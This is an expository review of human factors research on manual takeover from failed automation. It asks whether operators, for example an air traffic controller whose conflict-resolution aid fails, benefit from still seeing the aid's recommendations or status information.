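# Should operators who take over from a failed automated system see its recommendations?

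## Manual takeover, recommendations and the designer's options

A manual takeover happens when a person assumes control of a task that an automated system was performing or advising on. Pilots take over from autopilots, plant operators from process controllers, and people with diabetes from the software that runs their insulin pumps. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system that carries out on its own a function a human formerly performed. Many such systems also give advice, such as a steering cue, a dose or a route. Their designers have to decide in advance whether that advice will stay on the screen when the system fails, disappear, or be replaced by plain information about the situation.

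The choice is difficult because the person taking over has often been watching for a long time without doing much and needs help quickly, but the most readily available help comes from the system that has just failed.

### A controller whose aid has failed

An air traffic controller in charge of one sector of upper airspace spends much of the job keeping aircraft out of each other's protected zones. *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) describes the zone as a cylinder around each aircraft, 5 nautical miles in radius and 2,000 feet in height. Two aircraft are in conflict when one is predicted to enter the other's cylinder. The controller resolves the conflict by telling a pilot to change altitude, heading or speed.

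A conflict-resolution aid does part of this work by predicting where each aircraft will be, finding the conflicts and recommending a manoeuvre. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) described such aids as not yet in operational use, unlike the simpler aids that only detect conflicts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count conflict resolution among the critical uses of AI in air traffic control in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight.

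Suppose aircraft A and B are converging at 35,000 feet and will lose separation in six minutes. The aid recommends that A climb to 37,000 feet. If the controller accepts, the aid transmits the instruction to the cockpit. Aircraft C is cruising at 37,000 feet, near where A would level off. Before the controller answers, an alarm sounds, with a message that the aid has failed.

The controller now works with a fallback, the arrangement that keeps a task under control after the automation fails. It consists of a person with a set of displays and controls, in this case the radar screen, the labels beside each aircraft and the radio. Gaube and colleagues note that many organisations keep basic backup systems for the worst cases, with just enough functionality to land every aircraft as soon as possible. The controller cannot stop the traffic to think.

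Kim and colleagues simulated a simplified version of this takeover. Participants supervised a fully automated sector for 7 or 29 minutes, with about twelve aircraft at a time. Then an alarm sounded, the automation shut off, and they had to handle four remaining conflicts by hand. Return-to-manual performance is how quickly and accurately people do this.

### Four kinds of failure

The alarm has told the controller very little about the advice to climb. Four quite different things may have happened.

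The aid's software may have crashed, as in the simulation by Kim and colleagues, so that it produces no new advice. The advice still on the screen dates from before the crash. It was probably as good as usual when the aid computed it, unless the fault that caused the crash had already corrupted the output.

The aid may also be running but giving wrong output. Wickens used this failure in an experiment with people who had air traffic control experience. The aid advised a climb that would have resolved one conflict but caused another with a third aircraft. Gaube and colleagues list the same fault, and mention that an aid may lack information that the controller has. Output can also be wrong when nothing is broken. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) call it a design-induced failure when equipment works as its makers programmed it, in a situation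 they did not foresee. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) also draws attention to automation that performs as designed and still leads to safety events. In the example, the aid's output is wrong in the case where the climb sends A towards C.

A different problem arises when the aid calculates correctly from bad input data, such as a false altitude for C. According to van Paassen and colleagues, calculation faults are rare, and failing sensors and actuators cause most of the basic breakdowns. They discuss MCAS, the system on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. On the two flights that crashed, the sensor indicated this from the start, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. They argue that a person who saw that signal and understood how aircraft fly would have concluded that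 the sensor was faulty. However, the pilots' instruments did not show the signal. Bad data can also affect displays without recommendations. If the radar label wrongly puts C at 39,000 feet, the controller will still see that false altitude after the recommendation is removed.

In the last case, the aid can still advise but can no longer act. The data link to the aircraft is down, so the controller must read instructions to pilots over the radio. This fault does not make the climb a worse idea.

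The controller can receive the same message for all four. An engineer may not consider a sensor or an actuator part of the automation, but van Paassen and colleagues point out that operators experience any loss of the automation's support as a failure of the automation. Researchers have also been confused about which failures make a suitable test of human performance. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, attribute this confusion to how little anyone had explained the concept of automation failure.

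So a failed aid may still give correct advice. Designers need to know its reliability after failure, meaning the probability that a recommendation is correct given that a takeover has occurred. This can differ greatly from the aid's accuracy in normal operation. The aid in Wickens's experiment gave good advice in five trials out of six, or 83 per cent. In a control room where every takeover follows a broken data link, the same aid's advice at takeover would still be right about 83 per cent of the time, provided link faults are unrelated to the traffic. In a control room where people take over only when they have spotted a bad recommendation, the figure would be near zero.

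### Recommendations and status information

A widely used scheme, which Wickens credits to a 2000 paper that he wrote with Parasuraman and Sheridan, divides automation into stages that match the steps a person goes through. There are four, and the controller's aid performs all of them:

- Gathering information: the radar picture, with the altitude and speed of each aircraft.
- Analysis: the warning that A and B will lose separation in six minutes.
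- Advice: "climb to 37,000 feet".
- Action: transmitting the instruction to A.

Automation can do more or less of the work within each stage. Wickens illustrates this with a collision-avoidance display, which might show all nearby traffic or only the most threatening aircraft. At a later stage, it might offer a choice between climbing and turning left, or order a climb. The degree of automation is higher when automation covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. In Wickens's lumberjack analogy, where taller trees fall harder, a higher degree of automation helps performance more while the automation works and harms it more when the automation fails.

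In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that frameworks like this scheme predict performance well enough to guide design. The stages are still useful as vocabulary, because the boundary between analysis and advice is also the boundary between status information (what is the case) and recommendations (what the operator should do).

People use "advice" loosely, so it is easy to confuse status information with recommendations. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, repeats a list of four types of computer advice: about underlying causes, relative importance, the actions available and how to carry them out. The first two are status information as defined here, and the other two are recommendations. The warning about A and B counts as status information even though a computer inferred it, perhaps wrongly, so a designer who removes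 the recommendations still leaves some machine judgements in place.

A recommendation's age matters as well as its content. A live recommendation is one the system keeps computing after the takeover. When the data link breaks, the aid can still revise "climb to 37,000 feet" as C moves. When the software crashes, the controller has only the last recommendation, computed before the failure and still visible or remembered. It goes out of date quickly, because an airliner at 450 knots covers seven and a half nautical miles in a minute, more than the radius of the protected zone. Blanking the screen does not entirely remove the last recommendation's influence, because the controller has already read it.

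### What can go wrong in the controller's head

The controller's next actions all depend on situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Kim and colleagues, following earlier work by Endsley and Rodgers, apply these three levels to air traffic control. Perception covers identities, altitudes and headings. Comprehension includes knowing how fast an aircraft can change altitude, and projection includes judging whether a routing decision will lead to a new conflict. A controller with good situation awareness sees C at 37,000 feet, understands that A would need that altitude, and foresees the second conflict before sending an aircraft into it.

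Overreliance means following or trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. The controller who approves every climb without a look at the traffic, when one recommendation in six is bad, is overreliant. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, observe that people may favour a system's suggestion even in the face of contradictory information, which here would be C's label, in plain view. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, attribute two kinds of trouble to overreliance, failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and these correspond roughly to two kinds of error:

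- A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it. The controller clears A to climb, and A climbs into C's protected zone.
- An omission error is missing something because the system did not point it out. Two other aircraft are converging in a corner of the sector, no warning has appeared, and the controller does not look there.

Removing the recommendation at takeover mainly affects commission errors. A controller who is used to the aid finding every conflict may keep missing those it didn't flag, even after the advice is removed.

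Anchoring is a subtler effect, in which a value or option seen earlier shifts a later judgement towards it, even when it should carry no weight. Suppose the controller knows that the recommendation is out of date and sets it aside, then picks 36,000 feet. That altitude is near the recommended one and still too close to C, and the controller never considered a left turn.

### Bainbridge's irony

Bainbridge wrote chiefly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, including the duty to step in when the automation fails. But a takeover usually means something is wrong with the process, so it calls for unusual actions and an operator who is more skilled and less loaded than average. Successful automation produces the reverse, because manual skill fades without use, and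 so does the ability to recall how the process behaves, which depends on how often a person needs the knowledge. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

She also observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift at the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once doesn't get this time and must decide on minimum information. The controller in the example has six minutes at most.

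Forty years of newer equipment have not clearly solved the problem. The aid has taken over resolving conflicts, but a modern controller, unlike a pure monitor, still does other parts of the job every day, so the loss of practice may be only partial.

### The designer's options

In normal operation the controller can accept a recommendation, modify it, override it, check it with a pilot or supervisor, or switch the function off; Gaube and colleagues list all of these. At takeover the designer settles how much of that choice survives. There are five main options:

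- Keep the recommendation. "Climb to 37,000 feet" stays up, live if the aid can still compute it and otherwise as the last recommendation, perhaps with its age beside it.
- Remove it, and let the controller work from whatever displays remain.
- Show status information only. The screen still warns about A and B and shows C above them, but proposes no manoeuvre.
- Show it on request. The recommendation stays hidden until the controller presses a key.
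- Show it after the operator has judged. The controller enters a manoeuvre first, and the aid's own proposal then appears for comparison.

Each of these options has drawbacks. Bainbridge warned that requesting a different display adds to the workload of operators who already have to make decisions at the pace of a changing process. She also thought it was not known how much operators would be confused by display changes they don't control, a concern that applies to any design that removes advice automatically. Operators well practised with computer displays may struggle if they lose those displays in an emergency. Asking for the controller's judgement first uses up some of the six minutes.

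The case for keeping the recommendation is that the controller has little time. Most of this case comes from Bainbridge's own account, in which the controller has not been following the traffic closely and cannot rebuild the picture in a few minutes, but may already have a correct answer on the screen. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, concluded that an imperfect resolution aid helps in both light and heavy traffic, provided that its reliability stays above a threshold. For aids that detect conflicts, Wickens puts the threshold at about 75 per cent. If only the data link has broken, an aid that was above the threshold before the alarm is still above it afterwards, and deleting its advice removes help when the controller most needs it. With other faults, the aid's ordinary reliability figure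 proves little, because its reliability after the failure is what must exceed the threshold.

However, a takeover is often evidence that the advice is bad, and the operator is poorly placed to check it. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible where designers have installed a computer because human judgement is inadequate, since the human then has no standard for deciding which of its decisions to accept. A wrong recommendation also seems to do more damage than a missing one. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, participants running a simulated process got used to a perfect aid, which then vanished for one group and gave a wrong answer to another. Both groups did worse, but the wrong answer cut accuracy much more. A designer who cannot tell a broken link from a corrupted altitude might reasonably prefer to show no recommendations. But comparing those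 two groups does not show how much the controller loses when correct advice disappears.

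## How well people perform when they take over

How much a controller loses without correct advice depends on what else they are missing. A controller who has followed the traffic and only needs a manoeuvre can use "climb to 37,000 feet" at once, but one who hasn't noticed that aircraft A and B are converging needs to see the traffic first, because they can't judge the instruction without it.

### What the operator has lost

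People who take a task back from automation they were supervising are often slower or less accurate than people who were doing it by hand all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a slide presentation, SA Technologies, a company that specialises in situation awareness, describes two central difficulties: detecting that the system has failed and understanding the state it is in. Poor understanding of complex automation and abrupt changes in workload make both worse.

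Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, reviewed research on cars, aircraft, ships and trains. They point out that people who have lost situation awareness must recover it before they can intervene effectively. In the air traffic example, the controller knows from the alarm that the aid has failed and can see on the radar screen where the aircraft are, but neither the alarm nor the screen shows which aircraft need attention first. The recommendation incidentally gives a little of this information, since advice to move A implies that A is in some kind of trouble, but it leaves out B and C. The warning about A and B gives the controller more of this information.

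A display cannot easily teach operators how the automation works. Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, observed ten two-pilot crews of working Airbus A330 pilots on a simulated transatlantic flight. The aircraft was leaking fuel at 1.5 kilograms a second, and faults in the automatic fuel management obscured the leak. The crews had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Better performance was associated with good knowledge of the fuel system and its diagnostic procedures, and with a suitable level of trust in the automation. The experiment had no control group, and good pilots may simply be good at all of these things. But the scenario illustrates that automation cannot recommend the right response to a leak it does not recognise.

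### Taking an advisory aid away

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice, to help with a navigation task. After the system failed, participants took longer to decide without it, and the slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person can approve a route with much less study of the options than planning one requires.

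Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, note that the loss in that experiment was greatest for people whose system acted once they had agreed to its plan. Their own experiment separated advice from action more carefully. Fifty-six engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify it, order the right repair and keep the affected part of the system under control during the minute that the repair took. One group had no help. Each of the other three had a different aid:

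- The diagnostic aid named the fault, which is status information.
- The recommending aid named the fault and listed the actions to take.
- The acting aid did the same and then carried out the actions, once the student had confirmed them.

Everyone worked by hand in the first of five 40-minute blocks. The aided groups used their aids for the next three and worked by hand again in the last. The aids helped while they were available. Students with an aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for the group without one. Students with the acting aid were also the fastest, taking 21 seconds per fault, compared with 28 for those with the other two aids.

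Once the aids were gone, all three groups identified faults faster than in the first block, and at least as accurately. The groups differed only in how well they controlled the capsule's oxygen. Students who had used the diagnostic or the recommending aid kept the oxygen within its limits much better than at the start, because they had been practising. Students whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse than at the start. Manzey and colleagues call the signs of this effect weak, and each group had only 14 members.

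This result favours neither recommendations nor status information. Students who had been told what to do for two hours lost no more skill than those who had only been told what was wrong. However, the aids were removed during a break between blocks, so nobody had to take over halfway through a fault. The experiment measured whether people could still do the task, and it provides little evidence about how quickly they can pick up a situation they have not been following.

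An aid that acts by itself does not always make people perform worse when they take over. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same task, by Lorenz and colleagues, in which one aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. After a complete failure, its users did better than people who had only received recommendations, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. However, they had a fixed interval in which to check and veto, so the two groups had worked under different time pressure.

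### Eighteen experiments together

The main statistical support for the lumberjack analogy is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the meta-analysis and defend its conclusions in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the analysts used ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by result, and counted two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. A statistic called Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It compares the conditions two at a time:

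τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √(pairs not tied on degree × pairs not tied on result)

A tau of +1 means that the result rises with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it falls with every step. For example, the last block of the experiment by Manzey and colleagues compared three aids, which make three pairs. The acting aid had a worse result than each of the other two, which tied, so τ = (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

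The analysts then averaged the taus across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |

A higher degree of automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also to reduce situation awareness and worsen performance after a failure. These are averages, and the nine return-to-manual experiments disagreed. Five found that performance after a failure was worse with more automation, three found essentially no relation and one found the opposite. Tau measures how consistently performance fell, not how far, so −0.34 does not mean that people did a third worse. The analysts counted commission and omission errors as signs of poor situation awareness, so some of the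 apparent loss of awareness is really people following wrong advice.

The analysts found the sharpest trade-off when automation went from analyzing information to giving advice. In the six experiments that compared the two, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. This looks like a strong reason to give operators only status information.

But the −0.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, the one by Manzey and colleagues (−0.82) and another from the same laboratory (−1.00). The others contributed no return-to-manual figure. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students with recommendations did as well as those with diagnoses, and all of the −0.82 came from the aid that acted. In that experiment, then, performance dropped between advice and action, one stage later than in the meta-analysis.

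A bigger problem for anyone designing a fallback is that these experiments varied how much automation people had before the failure, not what they saw after it. The two can be chosen separately, since even a highly automated system can either keep showing its advice when it fails or remove it. To test whether seeing recommendations helps at takeover, an experimenter would have to train everyone with the same aid, make it fail in the same way, and leave the advice visible for half of them. Most takeover studies instead measure how much having relied on automation harms performance, and that harm might be just as great whether or not the advice stays visible.

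### Noticing the failure

Someone who can still do a task well may not realise that it needs doing. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2021) compared automation that recommended actions with automation that carried them out. The study found no general drop in performance when people returned to manual control, but people whose automation had acted for them were worse at detecting its failure.

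In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied the same difficulty with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. Half had higher-degree automation, which automatically resolved conflicts by telling one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet once the student had accepted both into the sector. The other half had lower-degree automation, which coloured every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of those pairs would pass each other safely, so the students had to judge which ones needed action.

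Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts. Both kinds of automation handled 24 of these correctly, making them 80 per cent reliable, and missed the same six. When the automation missed a conflict, it gave no alarm and carried on with the other aircraft, so the student had to spot the missed pair and intervene.

Students with the higher-degree automation took 12.1 seconds longer than the lower-degree group to resolve conflicts the automation had missed, a moderate difference of a little under half a standard deviation. They did not miss significantly more of these conflicts. The lower-degree group was faster but had more false alarms, meaning attempts to separate aircraft that were not in conflict.

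An airliner covers about one and a half nautical miles in twelve seconds. To intervene, students clicked on the two aircraft and the simulator made one climb, so they never had to choose a manoeuvre. Almost all of the delay must therefore have come from noticing the pair and judging whether it would lose separation. Recommending a manoeuvre would not have saved them any time, but a warning that named the pair could have saved a good deal of it.

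The scenario also differs from a full takeover. An alarm like the one in the running example at least prompts the controller to start looking for conflicts. But a controller whose aid has crashed must find all of them, while these students had to find one missed conflict at a time with the rest of the automation still working.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked whether an operator's condition predicts performance. Every three minutes they paused the task and had the students rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. They compared each rating with the student's own average and with the group's average. Differences within individual students, who could do well at one failure and badly at the next, accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 85 per cent of the variation in response time.

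Workload mattered most. When a student rated workload one point above their own average, the odds of resolving the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolves 80 per cent of them would then resolve about 70 per cent. A one-point rise in fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.4, and students who were more tired than the rest of the group also did worse. None of these ratings predicted response time when Griffiths and colleagues analysed the two groups together, and the effects did not depend on the degree of automation.

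When students trusted the automation more than they usually did, their odds of catching its next miss rose by a factor of 1.36, the opposite of what one might expect from the literature on overreliance. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with the same higher-degree automation, rising trust had made students slower, by almost ten seconds for each point of trust among those who trusted it most. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that growing trust may sometimes reflect a better sense of what the automation will and won't catch.

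Other studies are also inconsistent. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a driving experiment with 69 participants in which those who trusted the automation more took longer to recover control in an emergency. But in a ship simulator, the cadet who trusted the autopilot most was the quickest to recognise that it had failed. A designer therefore could not safely use a trust rating to decide whether to show someone advice. The workload finding is easier to act on because it gives a reason to keep takeover displays simple.

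### Students and licensed operators

Most of these participants were students who had learned the task in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four measured return-to-manual performance. It studied en-route air traffic controllers, and its tau was zero. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so a pattern found in the laboratory may not appear in a control room at all.

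Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system guided the crews through procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack prediction is that it would fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

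Wickens and colleagues mainly object in their reply that a valve in the plant failed to close while the system guiding the crew kept working. The lumberjack analogy is about the aid itself failing, and a working aid could well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. This is a fair objection to the experiment as a test of the analogy, but it also makes the experiment more relevant to the choice of takeover display, because the crews were in much the same position as a controller whose data link has broken. Their guidance was still good when something else failed, and crews with more of it did no worse.

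Their other objections also have some merit. To measure situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators how important various plant readings were, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had only eight crews, so it could have missed a real difference. It also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt followed the lumberjack pattern.

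Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. Their objections weaken the evidence that professionals don't perform worse when they take over, but provide little evidence that they do. A designer working for trained crews can't assume that the effect will match the students' delays in size or direction, and would need to measure takeovers with those crews.

### Takeovers measured in seconds

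Driving research gives the clearest idea of how quickly a takeover can begin. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) collected 150 average takeover times from 36 papers. Three quarters of them were between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. Takeover time is measured from the car's request to take over, or from when the danger becomes visible if the car makes no request, until the driver first uses the steering wheel or pedals.

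Drivers may not yet be in full control when they make their first input. Only eight of the papers reported crash rates, which ranged from zero to 60 per cent. One experiment used eye movements to sort drivers into high-risk and low-risk groups. The high-risk group, defined partly by how little its drivers watched the road, crashed in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for the low-risk group. In another experiment, drivers reacted faster when the automation reached a limit than when it malfunctioned. They had also spent more time looking at the road and the displays in the car before the limit was reached than before the malfunction.

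Soares and colleagues found that drivers took longer to take over when they had a larger time budget, which is roughly the time between the car's first alert and the collision or shutdown it warns of. A slow takeover may therefore just mean that the driver used the time available. The budgets ranged from 1.7 seconds to a minute. In one experiment, the probability of a crash levelled off near zero once drivers had more than ten seconds.

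The 12-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured is longer than those ten seconds, but it is only a thirtieth of the controller's six minutes. A driver with two or three seconds to act can follow a recommendation or ignore it, but has no time to check it against the road. The controller has time to check the climb to 37,000 feet against the traffic, if the display still shows aircraft C.

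## How correct and wrong recommendations change what operators do

A controller who has time to check a recommendation may still not do so. In several experiments, people saw recommendations on a display, some of them deliberately wrong, with evidence for or against each one close by. Correct advice generally helped. The results differ on how much harm wrong advice does and whether status information is safer.

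### Pilots with ice on the aircraft

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tailplane stall, which means it suddenly loses much of its lift. The right response depends on which one has stalled. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, whereas a tailplane stall calls for pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps. Pilots can't easily tell which kind they have. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 airline pilots, 93 per cent of whom detected ice mainly by looking for it. But they can't always see the tailplane from the cockpit, and at night they see even less.

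Sarter, the human factors specialist on that project, and Schroeder tested two displays that might help. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Both displays were right 70 per cent of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so the pilots had some evidence of their own.

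Pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with correct information and 89 per cent with wrong information. If those rates applied to every approach, an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would produce stalls in about 39 per cent of them, more than with no aid at all. The aid would need to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match the stall rate without one.

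These stall rates combine the two displays. With either display, pilots did better than the baseline when it was right and worse when it was wrong, but wrong commands led to more errors than wrong status information. A pilot whose status display reads "ice on the tailplane" still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that the shaking doesn't match that diagnosis. This safeguard is partial because a pilot who believes the display will carry out the tailplane recovery anyway. Errors in the aid also did more harm when pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing.

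Bragg and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the situation. They suggest commands for problems that need an immediate response, such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They suggest status information where a wrong action would have very severe consequences or where the pilot has more time. This advice is sensible when an emergency is either urgent or dangerous to mishandle, but not both. A stall on approach, which the experiment studied, is both, so the two suggestions conflict.

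The adviser itself was at fault, but it kept running and gave no alarm, so the pilots were not taking over from a failed system. The conflict-resolution aid would behave in much the same way if it were recommending a climb into another aircraft's path.

### Recovering a failed robot

*A Tale of Two Suggestions* (Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova, 2020) is closer to the designer's problem because its participants had to rescue a machine that had already failed. The researchers had in mind a remote call centre whose staff help robots in hospitals, shops and warehouses.

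The robot was in a mock apartment, where it had to fetch a cup from the kitchen counter and take it to the couch. Each participant found it stuck in one of four ways:

- The cup and the other objects were on the dining table, not the counter.
- The robot was wrong about its own location, so a command to go to one place sent it to another.
- A jug hid the cup.
- The objects were in the wrong place, the jug hid the cup and a bowl sat on top of it.

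Participants picked from 17 possible actions on a web page and watched a video of the robot carrying out each choice. They believed they were controlling it live, but the researchers had recorded all 285 videos beforehand. Participants could also choose a diagnosis from a list of 11. They had up to 20 actions to succeed, and the shortest recovery took between three and seven, depending on the fault.

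The researchers recruited 200 people online, most of whom rarely dealt with robots, and put 20 in each of ten conditions. One group saw no suggestions. The other nine saw diagnoses, recommended actions or both, at 80, 90 or 100 per cent accuracy. The web page showed three suggestions of each kind, with more stars for greater certainty. When the recommended actions were correct, the best one came first. When they were wrong, the robot could carry out all three, but none was the best next step.

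The analysis estimated how much each kind of suggestion changed the odds of success. Converted from the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, the effects relative to no suggestions were:

| Suggestions | Odds of recovering the robot | Odds of choosing the best action | Odds of choosing a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 6.6 times | 2.8 times | No clear effect |
| Diagnoses only | No clear effect | No clear effect | 2.3 times |
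| Both | 4.8 times | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |

The estimates for recovery are very uncertain. For actions alone, the 89 per cent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, runs from 1.3 to 29 times. But the pattern is clear enough that people who saw recommended actions fixed the fault more often, while people who saw only diagnoses got better at naming it but not clearly better at fixing it.

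Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless favour showing operators both diagnoses and suggested fixes. Operators usually have to diagnose a fault as well as fix it, and each kind of suggestion improved the part of the job it addressed. They also infer that a diagnosis helps people resist a bad recommendation. Across the experiment, participants recovered the robot least often when the suggestions were 90 per cent accurate, and did better at both 80 and 100 per cent. The researchers attribute this dip to overtrust in an aid that is nearly always right. The dip seemed to be missing in the groups that saw both kinds of suggestion.

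The argument that diagnoses protect people from errors is much weaker than the finding that recommended actions help. The statistical model did not include an interaction between suggestion type and accuracy, so it could not test this argument. The inference comes from looking at groups of 20 people, where each person accounts for five percentage points.

The timing of the errors causes another difficulty. The suggestions were wrong on the second and twelfth actions in the 90 per cent conditions, and on the second, fifth, twelfth and fifteenth in the 80 per cent conditions. Someone who recovered the robot in four actions therefore saw the same single error in either condition. Differences in trust could only have developed among people who took longer.

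The experiment may also have understated the value of showing both the diagnosis and the recommended action. Whenever the recommended action was wrong, the diagnosis was wrong too, so participants could never use a correct diagnosis to spot a bad recommendation. The researchers acknowledge that experts might benefit more from a diagnosis than these participants did.

In this experiment, the robot's adviser kept working after the robot failed, which is the most important feature for a fallback. The adviser's wrong suggestions came on a schedule unrelated to the fault. Similarly, the controller's aid keeps computing good manoeuvres after the data link breaks. A real robot with a wrong estimate of its location might well base its recommendations on the same error. The advice would then be worst just as the operator took over, and an experiment with independent errors would make it look more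 useful than it is.

### Following advice against reliable instruments

Online participants had little information besides the video and the suggestions. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which people had perfect evidence on the same screen as the advice.

Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced each event and the response it required. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

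Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students working without one. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They thought the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so they were not acting out of blind faith in it. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

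Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. People who take over only after the aid makes a mistake do not get the gain from the events it handles properly.

Skitka then tested ways to reduce the errors in an experiment with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid. Training students that they must verify the instructions did not reliably help. Students who learned specifically about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many events. If a designer keeps a doubtful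 recommendation on the screen, a reminder to check it probably won't help much.

### Wrong status information

Warnings can also be wrong, so removing only the recommendations would still leave operators exposed to automation errors, and experience does not make them immune. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but that their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. The automation's missed conflicts showed a slight tendency to do more harm than its false alarms.

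Another pair of experiments with experienced controllers had a similar result. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their workload, but when the aid was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict by hand than with it. In each of these experiments the aid itself was faulty, but it was still running and nobody had formally taken over from it.

Since these aids helped controllers find conflicts, showing only the warning about A and B would not remove this kind of error.

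### Clinicians with two minutes to decide

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 35 doctors and other clinicians assessed 12 simulated cases of badly injured children under time pressure. They decided, among other things, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A narrator described the patient for about a minute and a half, and the clinician then had another 30 seconds to decide.

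Each clinician saw three cases without an aid. In another three, a display collected the patient's vital signs and examination findings as the narrator gave them. In the remaining six, the same display also showed an AI's risk predictions and recommendations after the narrator finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors, and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

When clinicians saw both information and recommendations, their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no aid. With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A direct comparison of the two displays does not establish that adding recommendations helps, because the odds were 1.44 times as high with them but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 2.14. Neither display made the clinicians slower.

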